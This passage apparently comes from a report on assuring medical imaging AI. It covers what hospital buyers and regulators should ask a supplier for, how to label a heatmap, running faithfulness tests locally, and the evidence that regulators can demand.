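| Hospital buyer | Whether to buy the tool and display its heatmap | Results on the hospital's own scans, attack and privacy reports, and a right to audit and retest |
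| Regulator | Whether the claim holds across hospitals and updates | The full assurance case, including failed tests, with access to the model and a plan for retesting |

The viewing software could label the mark "Area that most affected the score; may not contain disease". A radiologist could read that in a few seconds, whereas a similarity score or a robustness certificate would do little to help them interpret the patient's scan. The label should appear only if the faithfulness test supports the claim that this area most affected the score.

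The hospital should run at least part of the test locally, because equipment and patients differ between hospitals. The contract should give the hospital access to an independent auditor before purchase and after each major update. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can still buy the tool for its validated findings, but it should switch off the heatmap or tell clinicians not to use it as evidence that a finding is correct.

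A regulator can demand evidence that a single hospital could not obtain, such as results from several countries or access to a confidential model. Current US and EU device rules do not expressly require proof that an explanation is faithful to the model, so a regulator might start by asking the supplier to state what its heatmap shows and provide the supporting tests. The regulator should also ask for any evidence against that claim, since a supplier could write a persuasive assurance case by leaving out failed tests.
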